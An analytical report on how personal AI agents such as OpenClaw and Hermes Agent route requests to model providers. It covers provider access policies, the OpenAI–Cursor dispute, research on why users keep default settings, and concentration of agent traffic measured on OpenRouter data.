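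Most cases are easy to classify. OpenRouter, Vercel's gateway and Nous Portal all sell access to models, so they need approval to offer GPT, while a recipe app that uses GPT to suggest dinners doesn't. OpenClaw running on a parent's computer with the parent's own API key probably doesn't need approval either, because the parent is OpenAI's customer and the OpenClaw foundation runs no service between them.

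It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers hosted agents. A company might run OpenClaw for 10,000 customers on a single OpenAI account and pass along nearly everything they type. The product has its own features, but customers also get nearly direct access to GPT. The exemption applies to applications that would need approval "solely" because they integrate a model, and that word leaves OpenAI room to treat the company as an intermediary. The policy contains no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision, so a small company could find it hard to plan around.

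OpenAI required advance approval for applications in 2022, according to its changelog, then dropped registration that November and relied on monitoring instead. The new rule brings back prior review for a much narrower group.

Safety is a good reason to single out this group. A router can send thousands of people's requests through one credential. If one of them uses GPT to break into computers, OpenAI may see only the router's account, and suspending it would cut off everyone else too. A router that has agreed to investigate can find the customer responsible. This argument is weaker for an app that only suggests dinners.

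The same policy bans using OpenAI's models or outputs to train models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's own. Developers often call training a model on a strong model's answers distillation. OpenAI argues that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban covers using OpenAI's models to score or filter training data as well as to write it, and it applies to people acting on someone else's behalf. A router would make it convenient to buy answers in bulk under many names, which gives OpenAI another reason to vet routers.

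The safeguards argument is legitimate, but it also protects OpenAI's business, because the ban depends on whether the new model competes with OpenAI. A rival with excellent safeguards is still banned, while an unsafe model built for an unrelated purpose might not be.

Under the rule, access to GPT for Hermes Agent users who took the recommended set-up depends on an agreement between Nous Research and OpenAI that those users will probably never see. When one router buys from another, both presumably need approval.

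### Anthropic's rules on place and ownership

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on who may use Claude, calling the update a clarification of the existing policy. According to EconoTimes, the policy bars use in regions that Anthropic does not support. It also bars organisations that are incorporated or headquartered in such a region, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there.

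The ownership test excludes companies that a location check would allow. A router with its offices, staff and servers in Singapore could not use Claude if a shareholder in an unsupported region owned 60% of it, even though every request would come from a supported region. If an investor from an unsupported region bought a majority of a router that already offered Claude, the router would have to withdraw Claude from all its customers.

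The location test can also affect families. If the parent moved to an unsupported region, the agent's configuration file would still name Claude, but the policy would no longer allow its use. To enforce the policy on requests that arrive through a router, Anthropic may have to rely on the router for its customers' locations.

Anthropic also limits how other companies can offer Claude Code. Under its terms, a company that preinstalls Claude Code in its own product must leave the program unmodified and keep every login method. The company can't pay for its customers' Claude usage or resell it to them. Each customer must use their own Anthropic account, API key or cloud credential. These terms benefit users by preventing the company from quietly making itself the only route, and they also prevent it from becoming a billing intermediary between Anthropic and those users.

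### OpenAI tries to leave Cursor

A change of ownership nearly closed a much busier route in 2026. Cursor is an AI code editor rather than a personal agent, but it also depends on outside models, and its dispute with OpenAI is unusually well documented.

SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion in stock, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The deal closed on 14 August. SpaceX already owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and X, formerly Twitter. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

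OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains why the company decided to cancel its contract with Cursor, which it could do for a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms through distillation. OpenAI also cited a "new level of accountability" for its forthcoming model, Astra, and said that Cursor would get no future models. It said the notice period was the longest the contract allowed.

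In *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were talking. According to the article, after the cutoff developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, but the keys would not have worked for Cursor's automatic model selection, background and cloud agents, scheduled automations or code completion.

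Several of those features run in the background, like the parent's inbox watcher, and depend on whatever supply the product's maker has arranged.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week. The product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and said the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but its announcement described these protections only in general terms.

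Musk's admission is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's side. He made it under oath and against his own interest, and his company was about to control a large stream of OpenAI's outputs. But the evidence concerned xAI. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, and it praised Cursor's team after nearly four years of working together.

Letting developers keep their own keys fits less well with a fear of copying, since an editor that displays an answer can also record it. But the planned cutoff would still have reduced the risk. SpaceX could no longer have generated answers in bulk on its own contract, and OpenAI could have suspended each user's account separately.

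The December agreement suggests that OpenAI could get at least some of the protection it wanted without closing the route, though perhaps SpaceX would not have agreed without the threat. Either way, Cursor's customers spent three months unsure whether part of their set-up would keep working, because of a dispute in which they had no say.

### Running OpenAI's model inside Claude Code

In August 2026, a smaller dispute raised the reverse question of whether a developer that makes a framework would tolerate a rival's model in it. 冬梅 (2026) describes the dispute in detail in *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷*.

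In July a developer known as Theo observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on some tasks inside Anthropic's Claude Code than inside OpenAI's own Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex, then published instructions for using the model in Claude Code. The user leaves Claude Code unmodified and runs a proxy, a small program on the same computer that forwards Claude Code's requests to OpenAI. This changes the model but keeps the same tools and permissions. Sottiaux promised to reset users' limits if anyone blocked the method.

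A month later Alex Getman built the same set-up, and Anthropic suspended his account. The notice cited only "suspicious signals". Getman appealed, posted about the suspension on X and warned others not to copy his set-up for the time being, but said he didn't know whether the proxy was the cause.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered that Anthropic does not ban people for using other models in its harness. He said that a different automated check on accounts was "almost certainly" responsible, and that Claude Code supports other models through proxies such as LiteLLM. Anthropic restored the account, but Sottiaux still reset his customers' limits.

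Cherny's explanation is believable. Anthropic's documentation describes how to connect Claude Code to outside gateways, and the company would be unlikely to publish those instructions if it prohibited the practice. However, Anthropic did not say what the check had detected. An automated system might flag a proxy that redirects traffic even if no policy prohibits using one.

Other developers were also using Claude Code with non-Anthropic models to save money, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*. Anthropic loses those requests but keeps people using its harness. When the requests go to GPT instead, OpenAI gains usage, but people have less reason to use Codex.

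For someone with a personal agent, the suspension matters more than the argument about harnesses. An automated check cut off Getman's access to Claude without any change in price or policy, and he got it back after the head of the product joined a public thread about him. A parent whose inbox-monitoring agent stopped working would be unlikely to get that attention.

### Protection or lock-in

OpenClaw's founder called Anthropic's April decision a betrayal of open-source developers, The Next Web reported. He was not a neutral critic, because he had joined OpenAI two months earlier and OpenAI stood to gain from annoyed Claude users. Analysts made a broader version of this complaint about OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal made access to models a way to compete and pushed the market towards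 tying models to their developers' own harnesses. Popular AI pointed out that an application can become very valuable while renting its central capability from another company.

The exemptions support this view. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compete with the outside products that the two companies restricted. In April, the price of the same tokens depended on whose harness sent them. The Cursor cutoff would have removed OpenAI's models from a rival's built-in menu but left them in Codex. A developer that cared only about cost or safety could have applied the same rules to its own products, as Anthropic's May plan partly did.

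The critics' case is weaker on how limiting these restrictions are. Neither company proposed to stop ordinary customers from using an API key with the framework of their choice. Competition also seems to have limited what each company could restrict. Altman courted Anthropic's unhappy subscribers within days, and Cursor could have kept about 95% of its traffic without OpenAI's models. Smaller products that rely on one developer would have much less bargaining power.

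Attentive users can take advantage of that competition. Others may not notice that a route has closed, because OpenClaw's fallbacks keep the agent working. If a developer refuses a subscription, the user could be billed by usage instead, and if Anthropic suspends an account, the agent could send the school's emails to MiniMax. An open-weight model on the user's own computer avoids this problem, because its developer can decline to release the next version but has no practical way to switch off the copy the user already has.

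## Whether people keep the default they are given

An OpenClaw user can replace the default model with one command. Psychologists and economists have long studied settings that are about as easy to change, and have found that many people leave them alone. Most of this evidence comes from pensions, insurance and search engines, so it doesn't directly show how agent users behave, but it does help separate the reasons people keep a default. Those reasons matter as much as the number of people who keep it. Whoever set the default has served users well if they keep it because they like it, but if they have never thought about it, the company that receives their requests hasn't had to earn them.

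### Four reasons a default sticks

To move the inbox watcher from ChatGPT to Claude, a parent might have to open an account, enter a card number and look up a command. Economists call this effort a switching cost. It mainly deters people who only slightly prefer the alternative, because someone with a strong preference will put up with ten minutes' work.

Inattention means that people don't reconsider a default, even when they would prefer another option. An inattentive parent might much prefer Claude and find the command easy, but nothing prompts them to think about switching, so making the switch easier doesn't help them.

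People can also read a default as a recommendation. Someone who knows little about models may reasonably assume that the software's developers picked a good one. Nous Research recommends its own Portal to Hermes Agent users, but people can also infer a recommendation where nobody made one. For example, OpenClaw's installer may propose GPT only because it found a ChatGPT login on the computer.

Finally, a default can keep people from ever trying the alternative. Economists call a product an experience good if people have to use it to learn how good it is. With such a product, people may think carefully about whether to switch and still choose badly, because they know only the default and have to guess how good the alternative is.

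### Pensions and the average default

The best-known evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the standard American workplace pension. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after automatic enrolment. Employees were much more likely to take part when they had to opt out instead of opting in, 50% more likely according to the summary in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). Many automatically enrolled employees also kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

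A later paper, *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller effect on long-run saving after accounting for employees who change jobs, withdraw their balances when they leave, or opt out of automatic increases. Two of the researchers, Laibson and Beshears (2024), put the long-run gain from automatic enrolment at 0.6% of income in a summary. Only 39% of employees whose contributions were due to rise by default accepted the first increase. Agent users will have similar interruptions, such as a new computer or a cancelled subscription, and each gives them a chance to leave the default route.

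Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from experiments that compared opting out with opting in. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the experiments with a yes-or-no choice, uptake averaged 27 percentage points higher when the option was the default.

The standard correction for unpublished results raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80 by adding eight results, mostly large ones, that it estimated were missing. Such corrections often lower an average, because researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. In this case, Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that researchers may not bother to report yet another strong default effect. They also warn that their checks for publication bias are less reliable when results vary this much, so the correction is weak evidence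 that the true average is above 0.68.

The effects vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular default. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were negative. Real differences between the experiments, not chance in who took part, accounted for 98% of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) contrasts this variation with earlier descriptions of default effects as "law-like".

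Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on other choices, which may be relevant to agents. They also had larger effects when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because two coders had to judge from each experiment's design which reasons were at work, and few experiments made switching really hard. Real defaults are sometimes harder to switch. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

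The meta-analysis also left out experiments that compared a default with active choice, where people must pick for themselves, so it can't show what agent users would do if an installer required them to choose.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

Web search is a closer parallel, because the default setting determines which company answers a person's requests. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, in March and April 2024. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches until two months after the first survey. In *Default Effects in Web Search*, Allcott et al. (2024) had registered the trial in January and filed an analysis plan in February, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results afterwards.

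The researchers excluded people who made very few searches, gave inconsistent information about their search engine or dropped out. Of the remaining 1,461 participants, 96% used Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four main groups.

| Group | Google users analysed | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches late in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
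| Control | 52 | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted and guided them through setting it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | 136 | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

(The Switch Bonus share leaves out people whose Bing results the researchers altered, as described below. The shares for the two paid groups include people who turned the offer down.)

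The researchers made clear to the Active Choice group that changing the default was optional, and only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing. For nearly all of them, the default matched their own choice, even though 56% had earlier given the browser's default as one reason they used Google.

Paying people to try Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users offered $10 to switch for two weeks, 58% did. The payments then stopped, and the researchers asked them to choose a search engine and reminded them how to change the setting. Of those who had switched, 33% stayed with Bing. Their opinion of its overall quality had risen by about 0.6 standard deviations. In an exit survey of people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

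Bing's share of searches during the two weeks rose with the payment, from 31% among people offered $1 to 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many people evidently cared very little which engine they used, but others wouldn't give up Google for $25.

In the Default Change group, 81% accepted $10 to use Bing for two days. Afterwards, nobody asked them to choose again or reminded them how to switch back. Among those who accepted and complied, Bing's share fell to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 38% of those who stayed with Bing said they had wanted to keep it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or had found it too much effort. If those answers are typical, about 19 of every 100 people who switched were still using Bing after two months only because they had forgotten or not bothered to change back.

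In a further test, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some of the people offered $10. They noticed that the results were worse and rated Bing lower, but Bing's later share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Google users had expected Bing's ordinary results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones were.

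### Why the results fit together

Almost nobody moves to Bing when asked, but nearly half of the people whose default is changed to Bing still use it two months later. Allcott and colleagues explain the difference with a model of how people choose. They estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they never reconsider their search engine. The rest each have an 82% chance of reconsidering in any two-week period. The estimated cost of switching is less than half a cent per two-week period, which is effectively zero.

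Inattention changes what people use only if they would prefer something else. Among Chrome users, 2.6% of the Active Choice group used Bing. Of 100 Chrome users with Google as their default, about 34 would be inattentive, but on average fewer than one of those 34 would choose Bing if asked. Asking everyone would therefore lead few people to switch, because most inattentive users already have the search engine they would choose. The researchers make the same point about Bing's low share in an article for ProMarket.

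After the default changes to Bing, the same inattention has a large effect, because most people on Bing would now rather be on Google. Straight after the change, 77% of Chrome users in the Default Change group were using Bing. If 34% of those never reconsider, 26 of every 100 people in the group stay for that reason. The remaining 66 of every 100 do eventually reconsider. About 21% of Chrome users chose Bing after a two-week trial, and 21% of 66 is another 14. The total is 40, the same as Bing's actual share once it had settled. (This isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers used these same results to estimate the model.)

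Very few people said they wanted Bing before they had used it, but many more did after a two-week trial. So Google's default seems to help Google mainly by keeping people from finding out what Bing is like. The trial may also have created a habit, which would look much the same in the data.

Bing users behaved differently. When asked to choose, 14% moved to Google, and those the researchers had paid to try Google first were no more likely to end up using it. They apparently already knew what Google was like, and some had stayed with Bing out of inattention or because switching was a nuisance. Only 65 Bing users took part, so this comparison is rough.

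Allcott and colleagues reject the explanation that people sensibly ignore their default search engine because search engines are free and differ little. If that were right, people with a strong preference for Google would have noticed the change and switched back, and not all of them did. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) found similar passivity where far more was at stake, in Medicare Part D, the American government's prescription-drug insurance for older people. Among people who received a default plan at random, those whose default would substantially reduce the medicines they took were about as passive as those whose default suited them. A parent may therefore leave the inbox watcher's route alone even if they would care a great deal about who receives their children's school emails.

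The Medicare evidence complicates the idea of a fixed group of inattentive people. In the working-paper version, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the variation in active choice to temporary changes in the same person's attention, so someone who ignores the setting this year may look at it next year. The 34% in the search experiment may also include people who would have reconsidered after six months or a year.

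The search experiment has other limits. Its participants were younger and better educated than American adults on average, and had signed up to take surveys for money. They used desktop browsers on their own computers, and switching could be harder on a phone or an employer-managed device. The crucial group, Default Change, had only 136 people, so the 95% confidence interval for persistent inattention runs from 20% to 41%. The 1.2% of the Active Choice group who moved to Bing were about two people, although the conclusion that very few wanted to move is still safe.

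People in the Default Change group had changed the setting themselves, with step-by-step guidance, so they knew that it had changed and where to find it. Someone whose installer picked the default may know neither, so the experiment could understate how long people keep a default that someone else has set.

Several of the researchers had worked at Microsoft, which makes Bing and supplied search data, and one had done litigation consulting for Google. These ties could bias the paper in different directions. Microsoft had no right to review it.

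### A simple formula for retention

A simplified version of the search model shows how inattention and preference combine. Let *a* be the share of users who never reconsider the default, and *p* the share of the remaining users who prefer it. If switching costs nothing, the share who keep the default is:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

With *a* = 0.34 and *p* = 0.30, this is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.30, or about 54%. So a default that only 30% of attentive users prefer would keep more than half of all users. This is an illustration, not an estimate for agents, because the 0.34 comes from desktop search and the 0.30 is assumed.

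The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

| Share who never reconsider (*a*) | Kept if 10% of the rest prefer the default | Kept if 30% do | Kept if 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 37% | 64% |
| 34% | 41% | 54% | 74% |
| 60% | 64% | 72% | 84% |

Inattention raises retention most when the default is unpopular. If 10% of attentive users prefer the default, raising *a* from 10% to 60% increases the share of users who keep it from 19% to 64%. If 60% prefer it, the same change increases that share from 64% to 84%. When nearly everyone prefers the default, retention is almost the same whether or not users are attentive. With *p* at 97%, 98% of users would stay if a third of them were inattentive, and 97% would stay if none were. A framework maker's report that nearly all its users keep the recommended model therefore does not show that they chose it.

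The formula treats *p* as fixed, but using the default can change what people prefer. For Bing among Chrome users, *p* was about 3% before the trial and 21% after it. With *a* at 34%, that would raise retention from about 36% to 48%. The formula also leaves out effort and assumes that inattentive people have the same preferences as everyone else. Both simplifications are easier to defend for search than for agents.

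### How far this applies to agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look at how people switch between AI models, but none measures how many people keep a personal agent's default route. The comparison with search therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

New models give people a reason to reconsider their default. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three model releases on the router OpenRouter. Use of each new model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks, even when its developer had no reputation for leading models. People rarely get such a clear occasion to compare search engines.

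However, OpenRouter's customers chose a service whose main attraction is its range of models, so they are probably more attentive than most people. When they adopted a new Claude Sonnet model, they mostly seemed to be replacing an earlier Sonnet, so Anthropic remained the developer. Every request in the data also went through OpenRouter, whichever model answered it, so customers could change models often without leaving that route.

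Other usage records show people staying with the same model. *State of AI* (2026), which is based on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a "Glass Slipper" effect, in which users who early on find a model that fits their needs stay with it for a long time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old versions of open-weight models in use alongside their replacements, and suggests that customers' existing set-ups probably influence which model they use now. It also notes that its snapshot can't show how quickly people replace models. Neither pattern shows why people stay, because a developer who tested six models and kept the best looks the same in these records as one who has forgotten which model the program uses.

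In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more AI assistants in the previous six months. The paper interprets this as a sign of low switching costs. For agents, it is better evidence on the fourth reason for staying, uncertainty about the alternative, because someone who has used both ChatGPT and Claude knows what both are like. It is weaker evidence on effort and attention, because a parent can open Claude to polish a letter while the inbox watcher keeps sending school emails to OpenAI.

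The same survey describes ChatGPT as people's usual starting point. Only 8.6% of its users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 31.1% of Claude's. An installer that looks for existing logins can make ChatGPT the starting point for agents too.

Whether people keep the default also depends on who they are and how they pay. Someone who installs Hermes Agent and edits its configuration file has at least seen the model setting and can probably change it easily. Someone who pays by API key is also regularly reminded of the cost. In the earlier cost example, the parent would see a bill of $214 a month and might well look for a cheaper model. A flat-rate subscription removes that reminder as long as the agent stays within its limits. As installers get easier to use and more people use subscriptions, the average agent user will probably become less likely to reconsider the default.

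Leaving an assistant is harder once it has learned about its user. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, describes a participant who stayed with Gemini for personal hobbies because it had already learned about their love of birds and a new model would have to start over. This applies strongly when the assistant's maker stores its memory, but less to OpenClaw, whose users keep the agent's memory when they change models. An OpenClaw user may still have spent months adjusting instructions to suit one model, and would have to check that another follows them equally well.

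People also have a reason to stay with a provider when their credentials for it already work. Switching search engines took almost no effort in the experiment, but switching an agent's provider probably takes more, because a new provider needs more than a few clicks to set up and test.

The strongest reason to expect people to pay less attention to an agent's default model than to a default search engine is probably that agents work in the background. Participants in the search experiment made about 11 searches a day and saw the search engine's name each time. The parent sees only a Telegram message about homework, which looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Side jobs such as summarising a conversation are even less visible. Scrambling Bing's results had no clear effect on how many participants in the search experiment kept using it, even though they noticed the difference. Agent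 users may not notice that a summary has got slightly worse.

The 34% estimate of *a* is probably too high for a developer who pays by API key and works with the agent all day, and may well be too low for a subscriber who set up an inbox watcher months ago and reads only its messages. These judgements rest on indirect evidence, but a direct test would be fairly simple. When OpenClaw's installer finds logins for both ChatGPT and Claude, it could pick the default at random for users who agree to take part, ask another group to choose, and check both groups' settings two months later. A comparison like Madrian and Shea's is also possible, between people who installed OpenClaw shortly before and shortly after the installer changed on 30 August 2026.

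## How concentrated agent traffic is

A default that most people keep becomes a chokepoint only if many people's defaults lead to the same company. Nobody publishes a count of all the requests personal agents send, so their overall concentration is unknown. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, which reports the number of tokens it routes for each model and app.

### One index, several layers

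Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Three companies with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for the three companies above.

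An agent's request passes through several companies, so the index has to be calculated separately for each layer. Suppose everyone uses one router and spreads their requests evenly over ten models from ten developers. The index is 1,000 for models and 10,000 for routers. Someone who saw only the first number would think the market was competitive, even though the router's operator could stop every request.

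Layers can also overlap in ways that users don't see. For example, a Hermes Agent user who switches from OpenRouter to Nous Portal may still reach Claude through OpenRouter.

A low index also reveals little about how much any one person depends on a single provider. If four providers each serve a quarter of all users, the index is 2,500, but a parent whose inbox-monitoring agent uses only one of them relies on that provider completely.

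### What passes through OpenRouter

Hermes Agent sends more traffic through OpenRouter than any other app that shares its usage data. According to OpenRouter, it used 52.9 trillion tokens in roughly the month to 24 November 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Code used 46.6 trillion. OpenClaw used 10.5 trillion in the month to 4 December and ranks ninth by daily use, according to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*.

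*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* (2026) reported that Hermes had overtaken OpenClaw in daily tokens. Some users complained that Hermes needed more tokens to do its work, which would make it look more popular than it is. Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* recorded that by 26 May, Hermes was using 629 billion tokens a day and OpenClaw 154 billion.

Even Hermes accounts for a small part of OpenRouter's traffic. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the platform's total at 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026. At that rate, Hermes has about 8% of the traffic and OpenClaw about 1.5%. Hermes has a much larger share among personal agents and similar apps. On 24 November, it used about 1.75 trillion tokens a day, OpenClaw 488 billion, and the next app on the list 80 billion. The concentration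 index for the five listed apps is about 5,800, and including smaller apps would lower it.

OpenClaw users sent requests to 504 models in the month to 4 December, but a few models processed most of the tokens. Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese developer StepFun, processed 29%, four versions of DeepSeek's Flash models processed 28%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 13%. Hermes users relied more on DeepSeek, whose models processed at least 41% of their tokens in a similar period in late 2026, according to OpenRouter.

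The table gives the index at each layer, calculated from these figures.

| Layer | OpenClaw traffic on OpenRouter, month to 4 December 2026 | Hermes Agent traffic on OpenRouter, a month in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model developer | At least 1,840 | At least 1,890 |
| Model | 1,360–1,380 | 940–1,020 |

(OpenRouter itemises only the most-used models. The developer figures are minimums because some of the remaining models probably come from the same developers.)

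The table omits providers, the companies that actually receive the text. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a request to one may never reach DeepSeek. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that 137 open-weight models on OpenRouter had a single provider in the month to 6 December 2025, while 14 had at least ten. OpenRouter's pages for OpenClaw and Hermes name the developers but not the providers.

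The leading models also change quickly. In the week to 9 September 2026, Tencent's Hy4 preview led the whole platform with 19.7 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). Six days later, Hy4 preview had fallen to 13.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna led with 17.4 trillion. Studies therefore go out of date quickly. *State of AI* analysed 100 trillion tokens in December 2025, a volume OpenRouter now handles in less than five days.

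Models can rank differently by spending than by tokens. If a cheap model at $0.20 per million tokens handles 90% of the tokens and an expensive one at $5 handles the rest, the expensive model earns 74% of the revenue. Zhang and colleagues found that the ten highest-earning model versions took 88% of paid revenue in the median week between February 2024 and October 2026. Token counts are the better guide to how much text a company could read, while revenue better indicates which companies can afford to buy a default.

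### The traffic nobody counts

OpenRouter's data cover only its own customers' requests. They leave out people who use a developer's API directly, sign in with a subscription or run a local model. OpenRouter's app rankings include only apps that agree to tracking, for which Demirer and colleagues report a 1% discount. The rankings also exclude requests that users keep private.

OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter is also a poor sample of OpenClaw users. It includes only those who select OpenRouter during set-up or add it later, as OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* explains. Users who accept the installer's offer to use an existing ChatGPT login are left out, so the data omit many of the people who would be most useful for studying defaults.

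This gap could reverse the conclusion about developers. If OpenRouter handled only 20% of OpenClaw's traffic and the other 80% went straight to OpenAI, the developer index would be about 6,500, not 1,840. Those percentages are invented, but no public figure rules them out. The data probably omit some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's traffic, because their subscribers have a reason to bypass OpenRouter. In the December figures, OpenClaw's top ten models included none from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, which had 1.2% of the tokens.

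Counting products instead of tokens gives almost the opposite result. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. This is good evidence that companies building agents depended on three developers, but it doesn't show how much traffic each developer received, because every product counts equally regardless of how many users it has.

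The selection also favours large companies. To qualify, an agent needed substantial public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in certain AI industry and safety groups. Thirteen of the 30 agents were business workflow tools, and others, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, came from model developers. The cutoff fell just before OpenClaw began sending traffic through OpenRouter in January 2026, followed by Hermes in March.

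Both findings can be right. A company that sells a finished agent may prefer a well-known model, while someone paying OpenRouter by the token has a strong reason to choose a cheap one.

### Using several models

Concentration does less harm if people already use several providers, which economists call multi-homing, and can move between them. *Demand for LLMs* found multi-homing in all four apps it examined in early 2025, two for coding and two for chat and role-play. In the coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second.

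But an app can use many models even if each of its users sticks to one. OpenClaw's users may switch between its 504 models all the time, or thousands of them may each have picked one and never changed it.

Demirer and colleagues studied company-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In a typical month in mid-2025, nearly 50% of the companies used more than one model, up from about 25% two years earlier. Most of the companies using more than one still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. The data cover businesses, mostly using OpenAI's models, and two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. Still, the finding suggests that a second account may not be a real alternative.

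Overall figures can also hide concentration within particular uses. For OpenRouter in 2025, Demirer and colleagues calculated a concentration index of nearly 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, all well above the index for the whole platform. Different models led in different uses. Inbox watching could be similarly concentrated without much affecting an agent's overall figures.

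### Quality, price or the default?

None of these figures shows that defaults cause concentration. People may all use the same model because it is the best or the cheapest, and there is good evidence that both capability and price matter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, other things being equal, a version on OpenRouter that is one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its share, and one that costs 10% more has a share about 6% smaller. They describe OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability, so these effects are probably weaker among people who accept whatever an installer finds.

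Rapid growth can produce high turnover even if no customer switches, so turnover doesn't by itself show that customers switch readily. Zhang and colleagues followed 28 highly capable model versions that were still on sale a year after launch. The typical version's share of tokens fell by 91% between its 4th and 52nd weeks. Over the same period, paid revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold, while the typical version's revenue fell by only 8%. If every early customer had stayed and spent the same while every newcomer chose something else, the version's share would have fallen by about 92%.

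Growth doesn't fully explain the falling shares. Customers who stay probably use more over time, so steady revenue may conceal some departures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost three quarters of its revenue share within four weeks of its successor's release in February 2025, far too quickly for growth to explain. Still, because growth alone can lower a model's share, a falling share is weak evidence that customers are attentive. This effect may also help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a version's lost share to newer models from rivals, while MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that new models rarely take demand from other developers' existing users.

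Versions lost share within individual apps too. In a group of 15 personal and similar agents, a leading version's share halved about every 13 weeks between April 2025 and November 2026. Many users might have changed their settings, or a few app makers might have changed their defaults, and the usage totals would look the same in either case.

The difference between OpenClaw and Hermes is the best hint that something besides quality and price affects which models people use. Both offer the same models through OpenRouter at the same list prices, but Step 5 Preview had 29% of OpenClaw's tokens and 5% of Hermes's. Defaults could explain this, but so could different kinds of users, a promotion, or a few very heavy accounts. OpenClaw users can also choose `openrouter/auto`, which has OpenRouter pick the model, and the published figures don't show how many requests use it.

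### A test that would show it

When a framework changes its default, researchers can try to measure the effect, but comparing total traffic before and after isn't enough. OpenClaw's new installer arrived on 30 August 2026. Its daily traffic on OpenRouter rose from 184 billion tokens in mid-September to 488 billion on 24 November, while Hermes's rose only from 1.61 to 1.75 trillion. This doesn't show that the installer sent people to OpenRouter. The installer looks for existing subscriptions, which should if anything have reduced OpenRouter's share of new users. Easier installation may have brought in more people, or a popular new model may have increased use among existing ones.

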